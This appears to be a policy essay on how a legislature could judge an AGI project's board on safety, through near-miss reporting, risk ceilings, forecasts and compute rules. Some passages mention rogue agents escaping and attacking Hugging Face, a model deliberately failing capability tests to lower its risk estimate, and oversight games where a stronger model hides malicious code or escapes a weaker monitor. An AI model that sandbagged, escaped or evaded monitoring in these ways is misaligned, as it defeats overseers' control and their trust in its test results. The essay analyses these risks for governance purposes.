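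Despite these problems, rough scores would probably be more useful than a plain count. A project that reports forty events, each scored at 1 in a million, has had a much better year than one that reports a single event scored at 1 in 200. Someone outside the project would have to do the scoring and would need access to its records. The nuclear commission stations inspectors at every plant, and the law requires operators to report specified events and faults even if no one was in danger.

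### The price of candour

If the public judges a board by the number of incidents it reports, the board can improve its record by reporting fewer. It can do this without lying, because staff can decide that an odd event falls just short of the definition, or fail to investigate it. A project that searches its logs thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't, because it will find more near misses.

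In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's. The crash led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set up a reporting scheme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports.

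NASA removes names and other identifying details from the reports before sharing what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. As long as a violation wasn't deliberate, a pilot who reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA hears of it from someone else.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected well over a million reports, but NASA warns users not to infer from them how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. This makes the reports very hard to use as a performance measure. Using them that way might also discourage reporting, since people report freely because nobody holds the total against them.

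After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, California's attorney general opened an investigation into OpenAI in September 2026, then issued a subpoena as the company disclosed more activity by rogue agents (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the attack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack*, 2026). The suit may well be justified, since Hugging Face was harmed and even aviation's scheme does not protect people who cause accidents. But another developer might decide to keep quiet about an escape that had no outside victim. SB 53's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million, probably much less than a large developer would lose from the publicity.

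### Accident counts and the six conditions

Neither kind of count would work the way an inflation target does. A count of catastrophes would measure the aim as directly as possible, but catastrophes would be too rare to provide regular readings. Near misses are more frequent, but estimates of how they relate to catastrophes are disputed. The board can also lower the near-miss count either by running the project more safely or by reporting less. Outsiders can see a crashed aircraft, but they would usually learn of an AI model's failed escape only from the project's own logs, so an independent body would need continuous access to those logs.

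Catastrophes can't be the measure, because a miss must be something the public can survive and the board can correct. The count would stay at zero through years of good or terrible management, and the first catastrophe might leave no survivors.

After a near miss, the board still has time to write a public letter. A legislature could require it to explain any event that independent analysts scored above, say, 1 in 1,000, and what it changed as a result. The law would penalize late, false or missing reports, but would not set a target for the number of events.

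## Estimates of the probability of catastrophe

The most direct safety target would be a ceiling on the probability of catastrophe. A statute might require the AGI project to keep that probability below 1 in 10,000 a year. The board could then miss its target before any catastrophe happened, which would be a great advantage over a target based on counting catastrophes. But somebody would have to estimate the probability, because it can't be observed directly as prices can.

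### What a ceiling would have to specify

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes how other industries set limits on risk. US aviation guidance allows failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing at most once per billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Many industries set two limits like these and require operators whose risk falls between them to keep reducing it until the cost of doing so would be grossly disproportionate to the gain.

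Drafters of a risk threshold have to choose a number and specify which harms count, over what period, and whether the limit covers the whole risk or only what AI adds to it. A limit on harm within 12 months would leave out a biological weapon that took terrorists three years to build. Where a danger already exists, as with cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the risk that AI adds. They would state that increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths.

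Borrowing the number from another industry would be risky. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the probability considered unacceptable is 1 in 10,000 a year under a British threshold for transporting dangerous substances, but 1 in a billion a year under a Swiss threshold for tunnels and fixed installations. The stakes are also different, since a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that all 8 billion people die amounts to an average of 800,000 deaths a year.

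Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in stating the tolerable risk outright. This limits harm to society, whereas a limit on computing power or on a model's abilities may restrict something harmless. It also puts cyberattacks and biological weapons on one scale, so a developer can spend its safety budget consistently. Developers remain free to find better or cheaper safeguards. A threshold also ties the estimate to a decision, and because it is set beforehand, nobody can see an estimate of 2% and then decide that 2% is acceptable. An inflation target restrains a central bank in much the same way.

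The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. Past incidents provide little data, and researchers have a poor understanding of why AI models fail. Developers know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might misuse them. A threshold also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates, and the uncertainty makes this easier. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the work among assessors so that nobody controls the total. For example, one assessor could estimate how much a model helps people acquire a biological agent, and another how much it helps them release it.

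Other objections are that AI has too many uses for a developer to be held responsible for all of their effects, and that people disagree about how to weigh lives, future generations and lost benefits. Koessler and colleagues reply that the law can specify which effects count, and that companies already make these value judgements implicitly whenever they release a model.

Their conclusion is that a risk estimate should inform decisions but not settle them. Its main use would be to help choose a *capability threshold*, a level of AI ability that triggers a set precaution, because testers can measure abilities with much less uncertainty than risks. Suppose that the law tolerates an extra 0.1% chance a year of a successful biological attack. Analysts think that 20 groups a year would attempt one, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. If a model raised that chance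 to 1 in 10,000, the added risk would be about

$$20 \times \left(\frac{1}{10{,}000} - \frac{1}{100{,}000}\right) = 0.18\%,$$

which is over the limit. Safeguards that removed nine tenths of the model's help would bring the added risk down to about 0.02%. Working backwards, the added risk reaches 0.1% when a model raises each group's chance to 6 in 100,000. That level of help becomes the capability threshold, and the project may not release a model beyond it without the safeguards.

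Experts still have to guess, but they do so when they write the rule rather than when they test a particular model. This makes it harder for a developer to skew the estimate when a release is at stake. But if there are really 200 such groups, the added risk without safeguards is 1.8%, and a legislature that saw only the test results would not know this.

### The reactor benchmark of 1 in 10,000

US nuclear regulators have worked with numerical risk goals for more than 40 years. A 1954 law required them to ensure "adequate protection" of the public but didn't define it, and they had no method for calculating how safe an ordinary power reactor was until the government's Reactor Safety Study of 1975. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a committee advising the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pressed for numerical goals. The NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation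 of the Safety Goal Policy*, describes what happened to those goals.

In 1983 the commission adopted a set of goals for a two-year trial, including that a large-scale core melt should normally be less likely than 1 in 10,000 per year of a reactor's operation. The commission dropped that number from its final policy statement in August 1986 and kept two objectives about deaths. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. The second objective applied the same proportion to cancer deaths within ten miles. Other accidents killed roughly 1 in 2,000 Americans each year, so the first limit came to about 1 in 2 million a year.

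In 1990 the commission brought back the core-melt figure, calling it a "very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging rules about accident prevention, but decided that the calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. A later NRC staff paper notes that the 1986 statement "was not a regulation", although it influenced many regulatory decisions. People often mistake the benchmark for a legal limit. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that reactor designs must meet it, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) also describes it as a US requirement.

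The advisory committee wanted the NRC's staff to use the goals to judge the regulations rather than individual plants, and the commission agreed. This is a useful precedent for an insulated board because the commission itself writes the regulations. But the commission could examine the results of its rules across about a hundred reactors, while the board would have only one project.

To estimate how often a core will suffer damage, analysts combine two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts from a mishap, such as a power cut, and follows the safeguards that then have to work, as in the precursor scores for near misses. A *fault tree* starts from the failure of one safeguard and works back to its causes. Analysts multiply the chances where several parts must fail together, and add them where any one failure is enough. The total frequency is

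$$F = \sum_i f_i \; P(\text{core damage} \mid i),$$

where $f_i$ is how many times a year mishap $i$ happens.

A hypothetical plant loses outside power once in 20 years. Its emergency cooling has two pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100, and both depend on a valve that fails 1 time in 10,000. The fault tree gives a failure chance of $1/100 \times 1/100 + 1/10{,}000$, or 1 in 5,000. If the operators then fail to restore cooling by other means 1 time in 10, this route leads to core damage once in a million years. A full study adds up many such routes. If 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables both pumps at once, such as bad maintenance, the chance of losing both rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000, and the frequency of core damage on this route more than triples.

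The accident record provides a rough check on the benchmark. American power reactors have run for about 5,000 reactor-years with one severe core melt at a large plant, Three Mile Island. If the true frequency were 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one such accident would be 39%, so the benchmark looks plausible. But a frequency of 1 in 1,000 would still leave a 4% chance of no more than one, and a frequency of 1 in 100,000 would leave a 5% chance of at least one. Half a century of operation has therefore narrowed the frequency only to within a factor of about 100.

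The world's nuclear reactors have a somewhat worse record than the benchmark. Five reactors, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have suffered severe core damage in about 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000 reactor-years, although American regulators never licensed Chernobyl's design. An AGI project would have no comparable record, since even 30 years without a catastrophe would only lower the upper bound on its yearly risk to about 10%.

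Recalculation can greatly change a nuclear plant's estimated accident risk. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a US group that campaigns on nuclear safety, compared Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. In the first calculations, Watts Bar was about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident. After recalculation, it was only twice as likely.

The reactor goals also omit what would matter most for AI. The 1983 statement excluded sabotage because the commission saw no basis for measuring the risk. Criminals who misuse an AI model, or a model that works against its own safeguards, are more like saboteurs than equipment failures. The advisory committee also wanted a goal for how well people operate a plant, but the available methods mainly covered plant design, and the commission treated operation as a major uncertainty that it could not quantify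 in the same way. The equivalent for an AGI project is how well its board runs it, which is what a legislature judging the board most wants to know.

### Engineers and managers at NASA

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a space shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. By the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

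NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two, Challenger and Columbia. The chance of losing two or more was about 1 in a million by the managers' estimate and 39% by the engineers'. In 2011, a retrospective NASA analysis put the risk on the earliest flights nearer to 1 in 10, so even the engineers may have been too optimistic about those flights.

Feynman reported that about 1 in 25 earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed, so the managers' figure did not come from experience with rockets. He suspected that NASA's managers wanted to reassure the government and keep the agency funded. The board of an AGI project would have the same motive if the legislature judged it by the project's own estimate. Averaging the optimists' and pessimists' estimates would not be a safe remedy, since the geometric mean of NASA's two figures, about 1 in 3,000, was also far too low.

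### Risk models for cyberattacks

AI researchers have begun to build risk models like the nuclear industry's. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a general procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Analysts break an attack into steps and estimate how much harm attackers would do without AI. Experts then use an AI model's scores on tests of hacking skill to estimate how a model that capable would change the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. A program repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges and adds up the results.

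In the simplest version, the expected harm in a year is

$$H = N \times A \times p \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $A$ the attempts each one makes, $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage from a success. If 100 groups each make 10 attempts, 2% succeed and each success costs $1 million, $H$ is $20 million. If AI raises $N$ and $p$ by half, and $A$ and $D$ by a fifth, $H$ rises to about $65 million.

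Errors multiply in the same way. If experts are typically wrong by a factor of 2 about each of the four quantities, and their errors are independent, $H$ will typically be wrong by a factor of 4. If the errors all go in the same direction, it will be wrong by a factor of 16. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, well-publicised failure. Since test scores are an input, an AI model that recognised the tests and deliberately did badly would also lower the estimate of its own risk.

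The cyberattack study compared human experts with language models on the same estimation task. If language models prove good at it, new estimates could be cheap and frequent. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the project's risk team might use the project's own models for forecasting, with the board's approval. That would be convenient, but the models would then be helping to assess themselves.

Ziosi and colleagues list several problems that such models have not solved. One is the choice of baseline. Many developers measure only how much risk a new AI model adds, and some compare it with their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, each may look acceptable, but after 20 releases the risk could be 6.7 times what it was. Another problem is that analysts have hardly any historical data on dangers such as loss of control, and researchers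 have not worked out how far expert opinion can replace it.

It is also unclear how to add up risks as different as a cyberattack, a biological weapon and the erosion of trust, or whether one unacceptable risk should rule out an otherwise safe model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* describes five levels of analysis, from simply identifying the worst case to producing a family of curves that show the probability of each amount of harm and how confident the analysts are. A legislature that wanted a single figure to compare with its ceiling would have to throw away most of the information in those curves.

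### The Compton constant

In remarks quoted by PC Gamer, Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, called on AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI, and said that "we feel good about it" was not enough. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that his own estimate was 90%.

The name refers to Arthur Compton, a physicist on the project that built the first atomic bomb, who considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to The Guardian, Compton put the odds at just under 1 in 3 million. Tegmark's paper with Engels and colleagues gives a figure of under 3 in 100,000, a limit about 90 times as high. Hans Bethe, who worked on the calculation, later said it had ruled out the danger altogether.

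The paper shows how someone might start to calculate the AI version. The researchers set a weaker AI model, the "Guard", against a stronger one, the "Houdini", in four games. In one, the Houdini hides a malicious flaw in a program and the Guard looks for it. In another, it plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company. The researchers rated the players in each game as chess federations do. A Guard with rating $E_G$ beats a Houdini with rating $E_H$ with probability

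$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}},$$

so a Guard rated 400 points lower wins 1 time in 11.

A project might do better by using a trusted model to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. But every step has to succeed, and three steps that each have an 80% chance of success have a 51% chance of all succeeding. For an overall gap of 400 points in general ability, the theoretical chance of success is 51.7% in a game where the Guard judges a debate, and 13.5%, 10.0% and 9.4% in the other three games.

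Tegmark's 90% is close to the failure rate in those three games. But these rates are for a situation in which the stronger model is trying to win, the gap is 400 points and no other safeguard exists. If a project had a 10% chance of getting into that situation, a 90% failure rate would mean a 9% chance of losing control. The games are also artificial, and Engels and colleagues accept that acting out an escape is very different from escaping.

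The approach seems more useful for comparing methods of oversight than for setting a legal ceiling. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends this kind of work for the most promising control methods, and reports that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

### Surveys and tournaments

People who distrust a central bank's inflation forecast can consult surveys of private forecasters, and there are also surveys about AI catastrophe. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The mean was about 16%, because some respondents gave much higher figures.

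Another group of respondents estimated the probability of the same outcome resulting specifically from people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, higher than the median for the broader question. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the difference probably comes from the wording and from who happened to answer. The median estimate would have exceeded a statutory ceiling of 7% only under the narrower wording.

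Long discussions have not produced agreement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people debated existential risks for months, with prizes for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy. The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the median among superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, was 0.38%. In a later project the institute brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. At the end, the worried group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

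Svensson proposed judging rival inflation forecasts by comparing past forecasts with what happened. In 2025 the institute made a similar comparison using the tournament's short-term questions. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts 8.6%, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions also had little connection with their estimates of extinction, so a legislature could not use a good record to decide whose estimate to believe.

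### Forecasts without an outcome

Prediction markets give people a financial reason to be accurate, but nobody could collect on a contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out. Even a trader certain of extinction would pay nothing for the contract, so its price would stay near zero whatever traders believed.

A prediction market could cover a disaster that most people would survive, such as an AI accident that kills 10,000 people within ten years. Its price would have to be adjusted for interest to give a probability. At an interest rate of 4%, a dollar due in ten years is worth 68 cents today, so a trader who saw a 5% chance of the disaster should pay only about 3.4 cents for a contract that would pay a dollar at the end of the ten years if it happened. An AGI project with billions of dollars might also find it cheaper to push the price down than to make its models safer. Other traders could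 profit by betting against the project, but they might have to wait ten years for their money.

*Reciprocal scoring*, which Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock proposed in 2021, avoids the wait. The organisers divide skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate. They then score each person by how close his or her forecast $x_i$ comes to the median forecast $m$ of the other group, for example with a penalty of

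$$(x_i - m)^2.$$

Everyone has similar evidence and the same incentive, so a forecaster's best guess about what the other group will predict will usually be their best guess about the truth. The organisers can award the prizes within days. In a test on questions whose answers could be checked, forecasts under this rule were about as accurate as forecasts rewarded in the ordinary way.

Reciprocal scoring is flawed because it rewards agreement. Someone who believes the risk is 5% but expects the other group to say 1% scores best by writing 1%. If everyone expects 1%, they all get perfect scores, even if the true risk is 20%. A forecaster who had heard about a hidden flaw in the project's safeguards would lose money by using that knowledge. Inflation forecasters can share a mistake too, but they will see it when the next figures come out.

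### Insurance and interest rates

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, and it can inspect a customer before setting a price. If cover for $1 billion of damage costs $20 million a year, and insurers typically charge twice what they expect to pay out, the implied chance of a total loss is about 1% a year. For medium-sized disasters, this might be one of the better outside estimates a legislature could get.

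A large catastrophe would bankrupt the insurer before it had paid for more than a fraction of the damage, so the premium does not reflect losses beyond what the insurer could pay. Congress capped the liability of nuclear reactor owners in 1957, partly because private insurers would not cover the full risk. In late 2025, several large American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related losses from ordinary business policies. A government-run AGI project might not buy insurance at all.

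Interest rates are a less obvious source. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that people who expect to die soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. A standard formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, is roughly

$$r = \rho + h + \gamma g,$$

where $\rho$ is people's impatience, $h$ is the yearly chance of extinction, $g$ is growth in consumption per person, and $\gamma$ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With $\rho = 1\%$, $\gamma = 1$, $g = 2\%$ and no risk of extinction, $r$ is 3%.

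The interest rate would rise to 5% if investors came to expect a 2% yearly chance of extinction, but also if they expected AI to double economic growth to 4%. A board that fulfilled its benefit mandate very well could therefore appear to have failed on safety. Government borrowing and monetary policy also affect interest rates, and many investors have probably never considered the chance of extinction.

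### Judging the change instead of the level

People who disagree about the level of risk may still agree about what makes it better or worse. Suppose that a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% and a worried expert puts it at 20%. The board orders a new safeguard, after which the sceptic says 0.08% and the expert says 16.7%. Their estimates are still about 200 times apart, but the ratio of new odds to old odds,

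$$\frac{p'/(1-p')}{p/(1-p)},$$

is 0.8 for both of them. A legislature could ask an outside panel for its median ratio, and judge the board by whether its decisions had reduced the odds of catastrophe.

Nuclear regulators already set numerical limits on increases in estimated risk. Since 1998, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on changes to existing plants has limited how much they can raise the estimated frequency of core damage. An increase of less than 1 in a million per year is generally accepted, unless the plant's total risk looks unusually high. Analysts can calculate a small change in risk more reliably than the total, because the estimates before and after the change use the same model and many of the errors cancel out.

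Comparing the estimates at the start and end of a board's term would be unfair, however. The estimate might rise because a rival state had stolen a model or because researchers elsewhere had found a new danger. Like counts of near misses, it might also rise because the board had looked hard for flaws in its own project and reported them. The panel should therefore use the same information to estimate the risk with and without a particular decision. Like judging a central bank by its forecast, this leaves out shocks that the board could not have foreseen.

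The panel would also need a rule for changes of method, since a board could claim credit for a recalculation like the one that improved Watts Bar's figure. The panel could deal with this by applying the new method to the old project as well.

Even a reliable estimate of the change in risk would not show whether the remaining risk was tolerable. The sceptic would probably let the project continue at 0.08%, and the worried expert would want to stop it at 16.7%, although both approve of the new safeguard. Small increases also accumulate, so ten decisions that each raise the odds by 5% raise them by 63% in total. A panel could tell a legislature that the board had made sensible decisions, but the legislature would still have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

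### Risk estimates and the six conditions

An estimate of the chance of catastrophe is closer to the aim of a safety mandate than any test score, and the board can see a high estimate while it still has time to act. People outside the project can produce the estimate if the law gives them access to the project's models and records. They can also update it every month, but monthly estimates from one panel largely repeat the same opinion.

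The estimate would depend on the board's decisions and also on how well the board persuaded the panel. Public funding and independent members would help, but the panel would still rely on the project's staff for much of its information.

Outsiders could check the panel's arithmetic, evidence and consistency, but not whether its estimate was right. Cavallo could show that Argentina's official inflation rate was false because shoppers were paying the real prices every day. But if an AGI project reported a yearly risk of 0.01% when the true figure was 1%, people would probably see no sign of the error until the catastrophe happened.

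## Rules about what the project does

An inspector with access to an AGI project's records could check whether the project ran a test by a certain date or used a tenth of its computing power for safety research, although nobody can check an estimate of the chance of catastrophe against the truth. A legislature could therefore judge the board by its conduct instead of its results. The US Congress once considered something similar for the Federal Reserve.

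### A formula for interest rates

In July 2014 the House of Representatives held hearings on H.R. 5018, a bill that contained a formula for the Fed's main interest rate:

$$i = \pi + 0.5\,x + 0.5\,(\pi - 2) + 2.$$

Here $\pi$ is inflation over the previous four quarters and $x$ is the percentage by which output is above its potential. If inflation is 3% and output is 2% below potential, the formula gives a rate of 4.5%. Economists call the formula the Taylor rule, after John Taylor, who proposed it in 1993.

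The Fed would have had to publish its own rule for setting rates, report whether it substantially matched the formula, and justify in detail any difference. It could have departed from its plans if market conditions changed, but would have had to explain why to Congress and the comptroller general within 48 hours. Taylor supported the bill. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, said that committing to a mathematical rule would be "a grave mistake". The bill never became law.

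Walsh tested the idea in a 2015 paper, using a model of the US economy fitted to data from 1984 to 2007. The government can judge the central bank by inflation, by how closely it follows the bill's formula, or by a weighted mixture of the two. In all six versions of the model, the weight on the formula that served the public best was zero. In one version, even a weight of 0.05 made the public's loss almost 50 times as large.

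Walsh's formula first compared output with its trend, roughly as the bill did. Walsh then compared output with its efficient level, which is what the economy would produce without distortions such as monopoly pricing. The best weight on the formula was now above zero in all six versions, and in one of them the best weight on inflation fell to zero. But no statistics office can observe efficient output, so a legislature would have trouble writing the better rule into law.

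A rule of this kind is easy to check, but it can stop working well when conditions change. The final 2 in the formula assumes that the interest rate will average 2% after inflation. If the right average falls to 0.5%, the formula sets the rate 1.5 points too high every year. If inflation is 1% and output is 6% below potential, the formula gives a rate of −0.5%. When the Fed's rate was stuck near zero after 2008, the Fed bought bonds instead, and the formula has no term for bond purchases. When an old tool stops working, a central bank with an inflation target has more reason to find a new one than a central bank that must follow a formula for the old tool.

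Walsh saw a further difficulty with financial stability, which has no agreed measure and which regulators pursue with several tools at once. Judging regulators by their use of one tool may lead them to neglect the others. The board of an AGI project would be in much the same position. However, *Goals versus Rules as Central Bank Performance Measures* (Walsh, 2016) describes a flexible rule, from which the central bank may depart if it explains why, much as the governor of the Bank of England explains a missed target.

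### A share of computing power for safety

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to research on controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 the two leaders of the team doing this research resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI had apparently not settled whether the promise meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year.

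The promised amount would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's computing power each year as the total grew. If the total doubled annually, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 2.5% of the total after three years. A statute would have to require a share of current computing power and define what counts towards the total.

A company's safety share depends on which total it is measured against and what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its computing power for research on making models more capable, 4% for other research, and 4% for programs that watch for misuse. Most of the rest serves customers or sits idle. The company could report a safety share of 4% of all its computing power, 6% of its research computing, or 8% of all its computing power if it included the monitoring programs. Anthropic's 6%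 estimate covered only research and development during one week, according to *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026). *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes computing power that OpenAI could also try to count as safety. If OpenAI monitored all its work with that overhead, monitoring would use a sixth of the total, and the company could meet a 15% safety requirement without doing any safety research.

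Outsiders could verify a share of computing power, though not easily. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job run on their chips, use AI to help sort the jobs, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An auditor would check the figures, and the company would describe about 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as not improving capabilities. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* similarly proposes that outside evaluators working inside the company monitor how it divides its computing power.

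The easiest way to meet a safety share without doing more safety work is to relabel other work. Training a model to reliably follow instructions makes it safer in some ways but also a better product. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is fuzzy and would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that belongs there. Dean and Larsen likewise count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety.

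These proposals would use the figures to limit capabilities research, which is probably better than using them to set a minimum for safety. Dean and Larsen think that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing power, the error would be larger than the 4% that the company in their example uses for research outside capabilities. But it would be small enough to detect whether the company had cut capabilities research from about two thirds of its computing power to a fifth. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for a different reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that safety spending is not enough. He thinks companies also have to slow the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

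A fixed safety share has some theoretical support. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. Committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless the safety research also advances capabilities. But these results rest on the assumption that the computing power goes to research that makes AI safer, which a legislature could not take for granted.

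No one knows what share of compute should go to safety. *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a pseudonymous proposal (ptd, 2026), takes its 25% from the share of a nuclear plant's capital cost that goes to safety. This is a weak basis for a statute, because building safety features into a reactor has little in common with research whose methods nobody has yet worked out.

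### Tests at set increases in computing power

A legislature could instead require the project to test its models for dangerous abilities each time training grows by a set amount. Anthropic had such a rule in its voluntary commitments on catastrophic risk. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the October 2024 version required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute* or six months of improvements made since the main training run. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better training methods. If a company doubles its computing power and its methods become twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

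An auditor can count chips and hours, but would probably have to rely on the company's own experiments to judge how efficient its methods had become. Counting raw operations, as the 2023 executive order did with its threshold of $10^{26}$, avoids this problem but lets the rule go out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given model by two-thirds each year, a model that once needed $10^{26}$ operations would need only about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ after two years, and the rule would no longer apply to it.

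A project can also run bad tests on schedule. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, reproduced on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admitted that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, such as having it reason step by step. Such tests can make a dangerous model look harmless, although Anthropic thought the risk was low in this case. The company had also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It said the extra time had improved the tests, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

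The change was sensible, and a statute that fixed the interval at three months might have made the tests worse. But the same company missed the deadline and extended it. Version 3.0 of the policy, adopted in February 2026, replaced the timetable with risk reports every three to six months.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

A capability threshold ties a precaution to what a model can do, so better training methods do not make it obsolete. Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in September 2023, was built on thresholds like this. If its models were about to reach one and the required safeguards were not ready, the company would pause development and deployment, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic then revised the policy seven times in less than three years:

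| Date | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Tests every six months instead of three; a written argument that a model is far from a threshold replaces tests fixed in advance |
| March 2025 | 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; AI research threshold split in two |
| May 2025 | 2.2 | The next level of security need not stop sophisticated insiders |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | No unilateral promise to pause; public goals and risk reports instead |
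| April to May 2026 | 3.1 to 3.3 | Clearer AI research threshold; revised weapons threshold; more outside review |

Most of these changes were small, and several made the policy clearer or stricter. The timing of version 2.2 is harder to defend, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard in the same month it first put the standard into effect.

Version 3.0 removed the central promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced the change. The first was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

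The second reason was that governments had become more interested in competition and growth than in safety. The third was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the later requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but said this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. It also argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

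Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders thought the company had simply broken its word, and that some concluded that safety commitments from AI companies were worthless. Semafor quotes a board member who described the change as a move away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast", which is something sailors do when they expect to be tempted. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, and anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that Anthropic would have competitors. Anthropic may still have had good reasons for the change, but a central bank that could drop its inflation target whenever meeting it hurt the economy would have the same trouble persuading people that it was committed to the target.

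Anthropic's main argument would also be much weaker coming from an AGI project. A project with no close rival could not argue that pausing would hand the lead to someone less careful, unless it meant a foreign government. Version 3.0 partly addresses this. Anthropic promises that if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a very capable model, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. But Anthropic decides whether it is ahead, and the promise lapses once Anthropic believes it no longer has a significant lead.

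Anthropic now publishes goals and grades itself on them, instead of making firm commitments. One goal was to build an automated system at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the participants in its public bug bounty. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this as completed in October 2026, nearly three months early. The work may well have made Anthropic's models safer. But the company chose the goal, the deadline and the method of assessment, so finishing early could also mean that the goal was too easy.

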